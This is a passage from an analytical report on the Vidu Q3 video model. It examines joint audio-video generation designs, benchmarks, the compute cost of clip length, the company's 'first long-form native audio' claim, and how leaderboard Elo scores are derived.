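| Wan 2.2 with added sound | 1.19 | 0.43 | 1.39 |
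| ShotStream with added sound | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| LongLive with added sound | 0.70 | 0.40 | 7.55 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that adding sound afterwards is "inadequate" for complex videos with several shots. The word error rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a Foley model is unsuited to dialogue. A fairer test would use a system in which a speech model generates the spoken line first.

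The joint models have a much smaller advantage in the other two columns. Wan 2.2 with added sound has the same timing offset as Wan 2.7, a newer joint model from the same company, and better lip sync. Sora 2 has the best lip sync in the table but a worse timing offset than all three two-stage systems. Alibaba employees also co-wrote the paper, which ranks Alibaba's own models, although ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first overall. Joint generation probably helps with speech, but these results don't show how much.

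### Two linked networks

Most joint models whose design is public use two transformers, one for the picture and one for the sound, which exchange information as they remove the noise. The open models Ovi and LTX-2 use this design. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro has two branches and a module that connects them, according to *OmniVChat* (2026), a paper on audio-visual dialogue.

Skywork AI's *SkyReels-V4* (2026) gives the most detailed description. It presents a model for clips of up to 15 seconds, made up of two networks with the same layout. Skywork started the video network from an existing silent model and trained the audio network from scratch. Both networks receive the same encoded prompt, which describes what should be seen and heard.

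Each layer begins like an ordinary diffusion transformer, in which video tokens and audio tokens draw only on their own kind and on the prompt. Then the two networks exchange information through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another:

*a*′ = *a* + CrossAttention(queries from *a*, keys and values from *v*)

*v*′ = *v* + CrossAttention(queries from *v*, keys and values from *a*′)

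Here *a* stands for the audio tokens and *v* for the video tokens. In the first line, a token for the sound of the thud can use information from the video tokens that show the tray. In the second, the tokens for the baker's mouth can use information from the speech. The second line uses *a*′, the updated audio from the first line, so the video is updated with audio that already reflects the video. Both updates happen in every layer and at every denoising step.

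Training keeps the two equally noisy. Let *z*ᵥ and *z*ₐ be the clean video and audio latents, *ε*ᵥ and *ε*ₐ random noise, and *s* a random number between 0 and 1:

*x*ᵥ = *s* *z*ᵥ + (1 − *s*)*ε*ᵥ

*x*ₐ = *s* *z*ₐ + (1 − *s*)*ε*ₐ

Because *s* is the same in both lines, the picture and sound always have the same noise level. The model receives both *x*ᵥ and *x*ₐ and predicts the differences *z*ᵥ − *ε*ᵥ and *z*ₐ − *ε*ₐ, which point from the noise towards the clean latents. This method, called flow matching, is closely related to the noise prediction in the first Vidu. Training minimizes the sum of the two squared errors, so the noisy voice and the noisy lips each provide useful evidence about the other.

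SkyReels-V4's joint model, however, produces only a low-resolution video with its sound, plus a few sharp frames. Further networks then raise the resolution and fill in frames. The sound is native by the usual definition, even though other networks refine the lips after the joint model has finished the voice.

### One network for all tokens

The alternative is to put the video and audio tokens into one long sequence and pass it through a single transformer. Ordinary attention then connects sound and picture, so cross-attention is unnecessary. JavisDiT++ works this way, but only its attention is fully shared. Video and audio tokens have separate feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time. *SkyReels-V4* credits another single-network model, Apollo, with tighter coupling between sound and picture.

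A model designed to link audio and video more tightly doesn't necessarily do so in practice. In a further experiment, *Beyond Co-Generation* blocked all attention between audio and video tokens and generated the clips again. Sound and picture then agreed much less often in two versions of LTX-2. Agreement fell only slightly in JavisDiT, which has two networks, and hardly changed in the single-network JavisDiT++. Audio and video could draw on each other in every layer of JavisDiT++, but the model had barely learned to use that connection.

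They also gave the audio and video different prompts. For example, the audio prompt mentioned a guitar while the video prompt mentioned only a musical instrument. LTX-2 then showed a guitar more often than it did with two vague prompts, but far less often than when both prompts mentioned the guitar. The JavisDiT models showed almost no effect.

The weakness seems to come largely from training. The researchers trained JavisDiT++ and LTX-2.3 further, with an extra objective that tied each model's internal features to descriptions of both the sound and the picture. Agreement improved in both models without a new architecture.

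Most users of commercial models may never notice this problem. If Q3 rewrites prompts as the first Vidu did, "a musical instrument" could become "an old acoustic guitar" before generation starts. Sound and picture would then match because the prompt specifies the instrument.

It isn't known whether Q3 uses one network or two to generate video and audio. *SkyReels-V4* lists it with Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 among the systems that generate both "within a unified model", but the paper cites only Vidu's website for Q3.

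### Aligning the clocks

Sound and picture run at very different speeds. A recording at CD quality has 44,100 samples per second, and a film has 24 frames. Compression reduces the gap without closing it. In SkyReels-V4, a 5-second clip becomes 21 latent frames of video and 218 audio tokens:

| | Per second | Duration of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent frames of video | 4.2 | 0.24 s |
| Audio tokens | 43.6 | 0.023 s |

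The networks need a way to match audio tokens to the latent frames they belong to. Transformers of this kind mark positions with rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the difference between their positions, so a network can easily learn to favour tokens that are close together.

Suppose the baker says "hot" two seconds into the clip, near audio token 87 and latent frame 8.4. If the model used these numbers directly as positions, the word would be about 79 positions away from the matching lip movement and far beyond the end of the video, which has only 21 positions. SkyReels-V4 therefore multiplies every audio position by 21/218, or about 0.096, which moves token 87 to position 8.4, near the lip movement.

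This only roughly aligns the two. A latent frame covers 0.24 seconds, almost six frames of finished video at 24 frames per second, while the "f" in "careful" lasts about a tenth of a second. The latent frame has to encode the exact moment when the lip touches the teeth, and the decoder has to recover it.

Sound adds few tokens. At SkyReels-V4's rate, a 16-second clip has about 700 audio tokens, compared with the 780,000 video tokens estimated earlier for the bakery clip. Linking every audio token with every video token would add about 550 million pairs per layer, less than a thousandth of the 600 billion pairs within the video. A second network still needs a lot of memory, which LTX-2 reduces by making its two networks unequal in size.

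### Tests of sound and synchronization

Vidu advertises "perfectly aligned visuals and sound in every clip". According to MarTech Series' *ShengShu Launches Vidu Q3 Reference-to-Video with Expanded Visual and Audio Capabilities*, when ShengShu added reference-to-video to Q3, it listed five categories of sound: ambient sound, motion-driven audio, atmospheric layers, Foley effects and emotion-driven cues. Some overlap, since Foley effects are mostly the sounds of visible motion. The company gives no measurements for any of the categories.

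MSAVBench, CAST-Bench, LongAV-Compass and SkyReels-VABench, four academic or company benchmarks from 2026, could have tested these claims, but none of them includes Q3. SkyReels-VABench, which is Skywork's own, has more than 2,000 prompts, and 50 professionals rated the clips, scoring synchronization and sound quality separately. Skywork compared its model with Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6, Seedance 1.5 pro and Wan 2.6. Skywork also reports a public vote that included Q3, but voters judged whole clips, so the results don't isolate the sound.

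#### Results for comparable models

The most useful benchmark for judging what Q3 might achieve is by Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *CAST-Bench*. They wrote 900 prompts, 100 for each of nine kinds of sound source, including speech, animals and instruments. For every prompt they also recorded which sounds should occur and who or what should make them. They then tested 12 models with 18 measures, four of which matter most here:

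- **Sound timing** estimates the offset between a sound and the visible action. The paper calls this "Sound-Source Match", which is misleading, because the measure does not check whether the right object makes the sound.
- **Lip timing** is the delay between mouth movements and speech.
- **Requested sounds** combines questions about whether each sound is present with an overall judgment of how well the audio fits the prompt.
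- **Correct lines** compares a transcript of the speech with the script.

The table gives results for single-shot clips. Lower is better in the two timing columns, and higher is better in the other two.

| Model | Sound timing | Lip timing | Requested sounds | Correct lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.19 | 2.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
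| Veo 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| LTX-2.3 (open) | 0.18 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.31 | 3.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Ovi (open) | 0.35 | 3.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

No model is best at everything. MiniMax H3 gets the most words right and has the best sound timing, but it has the lowest score of all 12 models for requested sounds. Veo 3.1 has the best lip timing and the second-cleanest audio, but only Ovi gets more of its lines wrong.

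Newer versions aren't always better either. Seedance 2.5 has worse lip timing than Seedance 2.0, and LTX-2.5, which isn't in the table, scored 3.15 against 1.11 for LTX-2.3. Guessing Q3's synchronization from its release date or overall popularity would therefore be risky.

Cuts make speech much harder to generate. On prompts with several shots, Seedance 2.5's score for correct lines fell from 0.92 to 0.72, and its lip timing worsened from 2.59 to 7.09. Liu and colleagues list conversations between several people and keeping voices consistent across shots among the main unsolved problems. ShengShu advertises Q3 for clips with several speakers and cuts.

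Longer videos have similar problems. *LongAV-Compass* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade videos of at least a minute. For synchronization in videos made from text, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.6 out of 5, Kling 3.0 3.5 and Veo 3.1 3.3. Some of the researchers work on Kling. These videos are about four times as long as Q3's longest clip, so the scores are more relevant to stories assembled from Q3 clips than to a single clip.

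#### How far to trust the measures

Automatic measures of sound and picture are poor at predicting which of two individual clips people will prefer. *VA-Judger* (2026) reports a test of seven such measures on pairs of clips that people had already compared. The measures chose the preferred clip in 50 to 57 percent of cases, while guessing would give 50. A combined vote of all seven reached 59 percent, and a model trained on human preferences reached 68.

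This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues, who report a rank correlation of 0.915 between their overall scores and human ratings. Both results can be right, because an error on one clip matters less when a score averages hundreds of them, and because Wei and colleagues' benchmark has several checks that the seven measures lack. Small differences between models still deserve little weight.

Lip-sync measures can score generated video higher than real recordings. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper by the developers of an avatar generator, reports standard confidence scores of 7.93 for real recordings, 8.05 for Veo 3.1 and 8.86 for Seedance 2.0. Generated lips are unlikely to match speech better than real ones do. The measure probably rewards clear, exaggerated mouth movements, which real people often don't make.

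## Whether Vidu Q3 was the first long-form model with native audio

By January 2026, several companies were already selling video models with native audio, so ShengShu's claim to be first depends mainly on clip length.

### Why longer clips are harder

Most of the extra cost comes from attention. Under the compression assumed earlier for the bakery clip, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, so a second of 1080p video comes to about 48,600 tokens. With full attention, the number of pairs is the square of the number of tokens:

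| Clip length | Tokens | Pairs per layer | Compared with 8 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 s | 388,800 | 151 billion | 1 |
| 10 s | 486,000 | 236 billion | 1.6 times |
| 15 s | 729,000 | 531 billion | 3.5 times |
| 16 s | 777,600 | 605 billion | 4 times |
| 20 s | 972,000 | 945 billion | 6.3 times |
| 25 s | 1,215,000 | 1,476 billion | 9.8 times |

Going from 15 to 16 seconds adds 14 percent more pairs.

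The total cost grows slightly more slowly than the number of pairs, because the other operations in a layer handle tokens one at a time. For *n* tokens, each a list of *d* numbers, a typical transformer layer needs about

4*n*²*d* + 24*nd*²

additions and multiplications. The first term is attention. With *d* = 5,000, a plausible size for a large video model, attention accounts for 93 percent of the work on the 8-second clip, and doubling the length multiplies the total by 3.9. Sparse attention lowers the total a lot but slows its growth only a little. If a model computed just a tenth of the pairs, as TurboDiffusion does, doubling the clip would still cost about 3.1 times as much.

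Modern software reduces the memory problem by computing the table of attention scores in small blocks and discarding each one after use. Storing the full table for 16 seconds would take about 1.2 terabytes at two bytes per score. The remaining memory use grows in proportion to the clip's length. Storing 5,000 numbers for each token takes 7.8 gigabytes, and during generation the model can overwrite them after each layer. Training needs more memory because the computer uses the intermediate results of every layer to work out how to adjust the network. With 40 layers, these numbers alone take up about 310 gigabytes. Engineers can spread the clip over several graphics cards or recompute some of the results, but both slow training down.

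Faces and scenes also have more time to drift in a longer clip. A model that generates the clip in a single pass can use the baker's face in second 1 when it generates her face in second 15, but it learns to do this only from training videos in which somebody stays on screen that long, and edited film contains few such shots. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the developers of LTX-2, an open model from the software company Lightricks, acknowledge drift and weaker synchronization in sequences over 20 seconds.

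A developer can also get longer clips by compressing the video more. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) builds on the latent space of Lightricks' earlier silent model, in which one token covers 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames, eight times as much video as in the bakery example. At that rate, twenty seconds of 1080p video at 24 frames per second is about 120,000 tokens, less than a third of the figure for the 8-second clip in the table. The drawback is that the decoder has to restore more detail from less information, so a model with longer clips isn't necessarily more advanced.

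### What "long-form" could mean

Sixteen seconds is long for a single shot. Shots in recent Hollywood films last three to five seconds on average, so a Q3 clip has room for three to five of them. It could fill a 15-second television advertisement, but only about half of a 30-second one.

Vidu recommends Q3 for comic dramas, films and short series. Episodes of short dramas, serials that people watch on their phones, usually last one to three minutes. A 90-second episode needs at least six 16-second clips, joined in five places, while 8-second clips would require twelve clips and eleven joins. Fewer joins are an advantage because a face, a voice or the light can change at each one. But a producer still has to assemble the episode from separate clips, and a 100-minute film would need 375.

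ShengShu therefore seems to use "long-form" to mean long compared with other AI clips, which mostly lasted between 5 and 10 seconds in 2025. Lightricks also used the term loosely in October 2025, when it advertised the "long-form capability" of LTX-2, which then made clips of up to 10 seconds with sound.

### Single passes, extensions, cuts and live video

Video length limits are easy to confuse because some cover a single pass and others include extensions. Google's Veo 3.1 makes at most 8 seconds in one pass, but users can reach 148 seconds by repeatedly extending a clip, according to *What Is the Veo 3.1 Length Limit?*, a guide from the reseller Atlas Cloud. Only the 8-second limit is comparable with Q3's 16 seconds, which is also for a single pass.

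Extending a clip also takes less computation if the model doesn't process the first half again while generating the second. In the bakery example, two 8-second passes then need 302 billion pairs per layer, half as many as one 16-second pass. How well the halves fit together depends on how much of the first clip the model can use. Grok Imagine, the video model from Elon Musk's company xAI, continues a video from its last frame, according to xAI's *Video Overview*. Sora 2 used the full source clip and added up to 20 seconds at a time, to a maximum of 120 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*. So of the two, only Sora 2 could use earlier footage of a customer who had left the bakery before the last frame.

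A single pass can contain several shots. In ByteDance's *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025), one prompt for Seedance 1.5 pro describes a fireworks festival, a cut to a girl about to confess her love, dialogue in Japanese and an embrace. Cuts can hide drift in the background because viewers expect the background to change, but the characters still have to look and sound the same after every cut.

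ShengShu released a streaming model, Vidu S1, in July 2026 and Vidu S2 in September. According to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, S1 lets a user hold a live video call with a digital character, with no time limit, and steer the video by voice. The picture is 960 by 540 pixels, a quarter as many as 1080p, at 25 to 42 frames per second.

DoNews' *生数科技发布Vidu S1实时交互视频模型* (2026), an automatically written news brief, describes S1's design as autoregressive diffusion. Such a model generates a short stretch of video by removing noise, adds it to the history, and generates the next stretch from that history and the user's latest instruction. If the model uses only a fixed window of history, such as the last five seconds, each new second takes the same amount of computation however long the call lasts. But the model loses anything older than the window, and small errors can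 build up because it keeps working from its own output. ShengShu hasn't explained how S1 deals with this. "Unlimited" describes how long a session can continue, so it doesn't make S1 a successor to Q3, which generates 16 seconds in a single pass.

### The models Q3 has to beat

ShengShu claims that Q3 is long-form, that its audio is native, that it makes each clip in one pass, and that no earlier model did all three.

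The second and third claims are plausible but rest on the company's word. Vidu's product page describes 16 seconds "in a single run", and Cloudflare lists clips of the same length with audio, which confirms what customers receive but not how the model makes it. The single pass is easier to believe because the first Vidu had already generated 16 seconds of silent video at once in 2024. It is reasonable to accept both claims as long as rival developers' descriptions of native audio are accepted too.

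These are the main models with sound that were available by 30 January 2026, the date of ShengShu's press release. Some resolutions come from documentation that the companies may have updated since.

| Model | Date | Longest clip in one request | Highest resolution | Sound, as described | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 s | 1080p | native | Gemini app, developer services |
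| Wan 2.5 Preview | September 2025 | 10 s | 1080p | synchronized with the picture | Alibaba Cloud |
| Veo 3.1 | 15 October 2025 | 8 s | 4K | native | Gemini app, Flow, paid developer preview |
| Sora 2, all users | 16 October 2025 | 15 s | not stated | clips with audio | app and web |
| Sora 2, Pro subscribers | 16 October 2025 | 25 s, perhaps joined | not stated | clips with audio | web |
| Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro, developers | October 2025 | 12 s | 1,792 by 1,024 | clips with audio | developer service |
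| LTX-2, first release | 23 October 2025 | 10 s | 4K | single pass | Lightricks' service, gradual |
| Kling 2.6 | 3 December 2025 | 10 s | not stated | single pass | Kling AI |
| Wan 2.6 | 16 December 2025 | 15 s | 1080p | native | Alibaba Cloud, Wan website |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 16 December 2025 | 12 s | 1080p | joint generation | public |
| LTX-2, open release | 6 January 2026 | 20 s | 4K | single pass | free download |
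| **Vidu Q3 Pro** | 27 January 2026 | 16 s | 1080p | native | Vidu website, developer service |
| Grok Imagine | 28 January 2026 | 15 s | 720p | native | developer service |

#### Google, Alibaba, Kuaishou and ByteDance

Google had the shortest clips. Fortin, Cobo and Vernade (2025) promised "richer native audio" in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*, but Veo 3.1 still makes 8-second videos, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*.

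The Chinese companies were closer. Alibaba Cloud's *Commercial Launch of Wan2.5-Preview* (2025) describes 10-second videos with synchronized audio, and The Decoder's *Alibabas Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* gives the resolution as 1080p. Three competitors released models within two weeks of each other in December. The first was Kling 2.6, from the short-video company Kuaishou. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025) advertises clips of up to 10 seconds with picture, voices and effects generated "in a single pass". ShengShu used almost the same wording eight weeks later.

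ByteDance's announcement of Seedance 1.5 pro doesn't give a clip length. WaveSpeedAI's *Seedance 1.5 Pro* gives a range of 4 to 12 seconds and says the model can choose the length itself so that the clip ends at a natural point. Vercel's *Seedance v1.5 Pro* lists 1080p video with dialogue and effects, generated in one pass.

Wan 2.6 came out six weeks before Q3, with a maximum video length within a second of Q3's. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.6 Series Enabling Everyone to Star in Videos* (2025) advertises videos of up to 15 seconds, with several shots and better synchronization of sound and picture. The full length was not limited to low resolution, since the reseller Runware's *Wan2.6* page lists a price for 15 seconds of 1080p video with native sound.

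#### Grok Imagine

xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) announced "native video-audio generation" on 28 January, two days before ShengShu's press release. Developers could request between 1 and 15 seconds from the start, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok Imagine API for text to video and editing tools*, while *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives a limit of 10 seconds for people using the chat apps. However, Q3 Pro had appeared in Vidu's change log on 27 January. Grok Imagine's developer service was earlier than the announcement of Q3 but not earlier than Q3, so it doesn't count against the claim.

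#### Sora 2

Sora 2 may have preceded Q3 as a long-form model with native audio by more than three months. eWeek's *Sora 2 Update* reports that OpenAI raised the video length limit from 10 to 15 seconds for all users in October 2025. ForkLog's *OpenAI and Google Unveil Updates to Video Models Sora and Veo* reproduces an OpenAI post saying that Pro subscribers could make 25-second videos on the web.

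It is unclear whether those 25 seconds came from a single pass. The same update introduced storyboards, which TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave Sora 2 two big upgrades* describes as a way to merge multiple scenes. If Sora 2 merged separately generated scenes, the 25 seconds don't qualify. However, OpenAI's post and Çelebi's (2025) *OpenAI’s Sora 2 now makes 25-second videos* both list the storyboards and the new limits as separate changes. OpenAI also had experience with long clips, since the first Sora on public sale, in December 2024, could make up to 20 seconds of silent 1080p video, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*.

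The best evidence that Sora 2 could generate long videos in a single pass is its developer guide, which lists 16- and 20-second generations separately from extensions. But the guide doesn't say when these lengths became available, and they weren't offered at first. In *Sora-2-pro longer videos not working?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that the service stopped at 12 seconds even for Sora 2 Pro. OpenAI may have added the longer options after Q3 came out.

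#### LTX-2

LTX-2 is a stronger counterexample, though sources disagree about how long its videos could be at its first release. *Introducing LTX-2* (Johnson), Lightricks' own announcement, gives a limit of 10 seconds, whereas the Japanese computer-graphics magazine CGWORLD (2025) reported continuous scenes of 20 seconds. Lightricks promised "10 s+" in a social media post, which fits either figure.

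By January, LTX-2's limit was clearly 20 seconds. Introl's *LTX-2* dates the open release to 6 January 2026 and describes up to 20 seconds of video and sound in "a single unified pass". GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model* gives the same length, at 4K and 50 frames per second. The open release came three weeks before Q3 Pro.

LTX-2's sound is native by any normal definition. HaCohen and colleagues describe a 14-billion-parameter video network and a 5-billion-parameter audio network that exchange information while removing noise. Anyone can download the model, so outsiders can confirm this, as *Beyond Co-Generation* did by blocking the exchange. Nobody has been able to run such a test on Q3.

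LTX-2 probably reaches 4K only in a second stage. Twenty seconds at 4K and 50 frames per second would need about a million tokens even with LTX-2's strong compression, and Johnson mentions "multi-scale rendering", which starts with a low-resolution preview. This doesn't affect the comparison of length and sound, because the second stage sharpens a clip that already has its full length.

Lightricks had been giving customers access to LTX-2 through its own service since October, so ShengShu couldn't easily dismiss it as a model for people who run their own hardware. The press release also calls Q3 the industry's first "model", not the first service. A difference in quality would do little to support the claim, which doesn't mention quality, and HaCohen and colleagues report results comparable to those of closed models.

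### The general claim

The general claim that Q3 was the first long-form model to generate video with native audio is false, whatever minimum length counts as long-form. Q3 generates clips of up to 16 seconds, while LTX-2, an earlier model, reaches 20. LTX-2 therefore meets any minimum that Q3 meets, and if the minimum is above 16 seconds, Q3 isn't long-form.

For shorter minimums there are more counterexamples, and they are older:

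| Meaning of "long-form" | Does Q3 qualify? | Earlier models with native audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 8 seconds | yes | Wan 2.5, Sora 2, Kling 2.6 and others |
| At least 15 seconds | yes | Sora 2, Wan 2.6, LTX-2 |
| At least 16 seconds | yes | LTX-2, perhaps Sora 2 for Pro subscribers |
| At least 20 seconds | no | LTX-2, perhaps Sora 2 for Pro subscribers |
| Several shots that tell a story | yes | Seedance 1.5 pro, Wan 2.6 |
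| Many minutes, as in film and television | no | none of these models |

The fifth definition probably favors ShengShu the most, since the press release describes Q3 as "designed for narrative production". But Alibaba Cloud had advertised Wan 2.6 in December for "multi-shot storytelling" and short dramas, and ByteDance had made a similar pitch for Seedance 1.5 pro the same day.

The claim can be true only with conditions that the release omits. Among the Chinese models in the comparison, Q3 was the first to generate more than 15 seconds of video and sound in one pass. It may also have been the first closed model from any country to do so, if Sora 2 made its 25-second videos by joining scenes. The claim about Chinese models would have been respectable, though Q3's maximum length was one second longer than Wan 2.6's.

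### The narrower claim

ShengShu Technology's narrower claim is that Q3 was the first model "to support up to 16 seconds" in a single pass. This excludes Veo 3.1, Wan 2.6, Kling 2.6 and Seedance 1.5 pro, which all generated shorter clips. It also replaces the general claim's vague "long-form" with a specific length.

The phrase "up to 16 seconds" doesn't exclude LTX-2, because a model that can make 20 seconds of video can also make 16. In the ordinary sense of "support", Lightricks was first. The claim is true only if the phrase means a maximum of exactly 16 seconds, which no earlier model had. That would be a trivial distinction, since by the same standard Wan 2.6 was probably the first model with a maximum of exactly 15 seconds for every user and resolution.

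Neither version of the claim is true of the whole industry. ShengShu probably compared Q3 with the Chinese services it competes with most directly and ignored an open model that was three weeks old.

### The longest single passes in late 2026

Several later models generate clips of about the same length as Q3's. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generates 4 to 15 seconds of video with sound, including cuts between shots in the same pass, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The research firm Sacra reports that Kuaishou's Kling Video 3.0 also has a 15-second limit, at up to 4K resolution. ShengShu's Vidu Q4 Preview has the same 16-second limit as Q3. OpenAI is no longer a competitor because it shut down the Sora 2 models and their developer service on 24 September 2026.

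LTX-2 therefore has the longest single pass among these models, at 20 seconds. The computation required is probably one reason the limits have stayed so close together. With full attention, going from 16 to 30 seconds would multiply the number of token pairs by 3.5. A user who needs 30 seconds can also often cut between two shorter clips instead.

Other methods produce much longer videos. Alibaba's Wan-Dancer, which *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* lists among the company's July 2026 releases, turns music into a dance video. The user has to supply the music, so the audio isn't native.

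## What the leaderboard rank measured

ShengShu Technology (2026) says Artificial Analysis ranked Vidu Q3 first in China and second in the world, but gives no date, score or number of votes. The rank could come from any of several boards, because Artificial Analysis ranks text-to-video and image-to-video separately, and now has a silent board and a with-audio board for each.

### The ranking in January

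It isn't certain which model ranked above Q3, but Grok Imagine is more likely than Sora 2. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, Grok Imagine went straight to the top of both the text-to-video and image-to-video boards when xAI launched it that same week, though the article doesn't mention Q3 among the models it beat. Atlas Cloud, which resells Q3, instead places Q3 second to Sora 2, with a score of 1,220 to 1,244 against roughly 1,250. But Atlas Cloud gives no date, leaves out Grok Imagine, and contradicts its own table by saying that Q3 "outperforms even Sora 2".

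Both accounts list Kling 2.5 Turbo, a silent model, among the lower-ranked models. Artificial Analysis doesn't compare silent clips with clips that have sound, so both accounts probably describe leaderboards for silent video. If ShengShu used the same leaderboards, the rank it advertised didn't measure sound, the model's main new feature.

PixVerse, a rival, made the same claim at about the same time, announcing that its V5.6 model, released in early 2026, ranked second worldwide for both text-to-video and image-to-video. Because PixVerse's developer is also Chinese, the two claims can't both have been true on the same leaderboard on the same day, but they could have been on different days or different leaderboards.

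### From votes to a score

Artificial Analysis ranks models by blind pairwise voting. For the bakery prompt, a voter would see two clips of the baker, each from a different unnamed model, and choose the better one. This avoids asking people to rate clips out of ten, which they do inconsistently.

A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives every video model a positive strength *s* and assumes that voters prefer model A to model B with probability

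P(A preferred) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

A model three times as strong as another should win three quarters of the votes between them. Testers usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. There the score *R* is 400 log₁₀ *s* plus a constant, and the same formula becomes

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The expected share of votes depends only on the difference between the two models' scores. Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent, rising to 76 percent with a 200-point lead and 91 percent with a 400-point lead.

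Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once, whereas a chess player's rating changes after every game. It finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 64 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 64 of 100. Gaps of 100 points would fit those votes perfectly and predict that A beats C 76 times in 100. But if A beats C only 60 times, no three scores can match all the results. The best fit then has gaps of about 57 points, which predict 58, 58 and 66 wins. Real votes can look like this if the models have different strengths that a single score can't capture, for example if A is best at scenery and C is unusually good at speech.

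Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any of the predictions, so the tester sets one model, called the anchor, at a round number such as 1,000 and scores the others relative to it.

### Tenth place in June 2026

Vidu Q3 Pro was tenth of 23 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June 2026, with 1,079 points. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared the lead at 1,211, which is 132 points more. The formula gives

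P(Q3 preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(132/400)) = 1 / (1 + 2.14) ≈ 0.32

So voters should prefer Q3's clip to a clip from either leader about one time in three. The same calculation for some other models on the board gives:

| Opponent | Score | Votes Q3 Pro should win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0, HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,211 | 32% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (third place) | 1,099 | 47% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 | 48% |
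| Sora 2 | 1,080 | 50% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,029 | 57% |
| Seedance 1.5 pro (anchor) | 1,000 | 61% |
| LTX-2 Pro | 904 | 73% |

The gap between third and tenth place was much smaller than the gap between first and third. Q3 was far more popular than LTX-2, which had offered long clips with sound before Q3 did.

#### Ties and rank ranges

Q3 was one point behind Sora 2, which is a statistical tie. A one-point lead means winning 50.14 percent of the votes, and distinguishing that from an even split would take roughly 460,000 direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis had 6,396 votes involving Q3 across all opponents.

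The leaderboard lists Q3's score as 1,079 ± 9, a 95 percent confidence interval. If Artificial Analysis collected new sets of votes many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce. When most contests are fairly even, the margin is roughly 680/√*n* points for *n* votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. For Q3, the formula gives 8.5, close to the published 9.

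The interval for the gap between two models is wider than either model's own interval because both scores are uncertain. For Q3 and Sora 2, it runs from Q3 trailing by about 14 points to Q3 leading by about 12.

The board also lists a rank range of 7 to 13 for Q3. The range comes from moving Q3's score to the top of its interval, 1,088, and then to the bottom, 1,070, while every other model's score stays fixed. Artificial Analysis has since adopted a more thorough method for its overall boards, which simulates the whole leaderboard so that all the scores can vary. "Seventh to thirteenth" would describe Q3's position in June more fairly than "tenth".

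### Whether the January claim was plausible

Most of the models ranked above Q3 in June did not exist in January. Removing the models released after January gives a rough idea of how Q3 compared with its competitors at launch. The second column uses Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from August 2026.

| Model | Text-to-video, June | Image-to-video, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
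| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 | 1,085 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,089 | 1,073 |
| Sora 2 | 1,080 | not listed |
| **Vidu Q3 Pro** | 1,079 | 1,060 |
| Grok Imagine | 1,078 | 1,076 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 | not listed |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,029 | 893 |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 982 | 1,004 |
| LTX-2 Fast | 929 | 930 |
| LTX-2 Pro | 904 | 872 |

Q3 ranks fourth in both columns and first among the Chinese models, 50 points ahead of Wan 2.6 for text-to-video and 56 ahead of Kling 2.6 for image-to-video. ShengShu's claim to be first in China therefore looks solid. That lead was significant because Chinese models ranked so highly overall. By 15 February, they held five of the top ten text-to-video places at Artificial Analysis and six of the top nine image-to-video places, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026).

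The claim to second place in the world is less well supported. For text-to-video with sound, Q3 was only 10 points behind Veo 3.1 Fast, so the two were nearly tied. For image-to-video with sound, the models above it were clearly ahead. ShengShu probably did rank second on some leaderboard, most likely one for video without sound, but Q3 was one of several models of similar quality at the time.

A model's rank with audio can differ a lot from its silent rank. In June, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 were level when judged with audio, but HappyHorse led by 84 points without it, enough to win 62 percent of head-to-head votes.

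### Arena's image-to-video board

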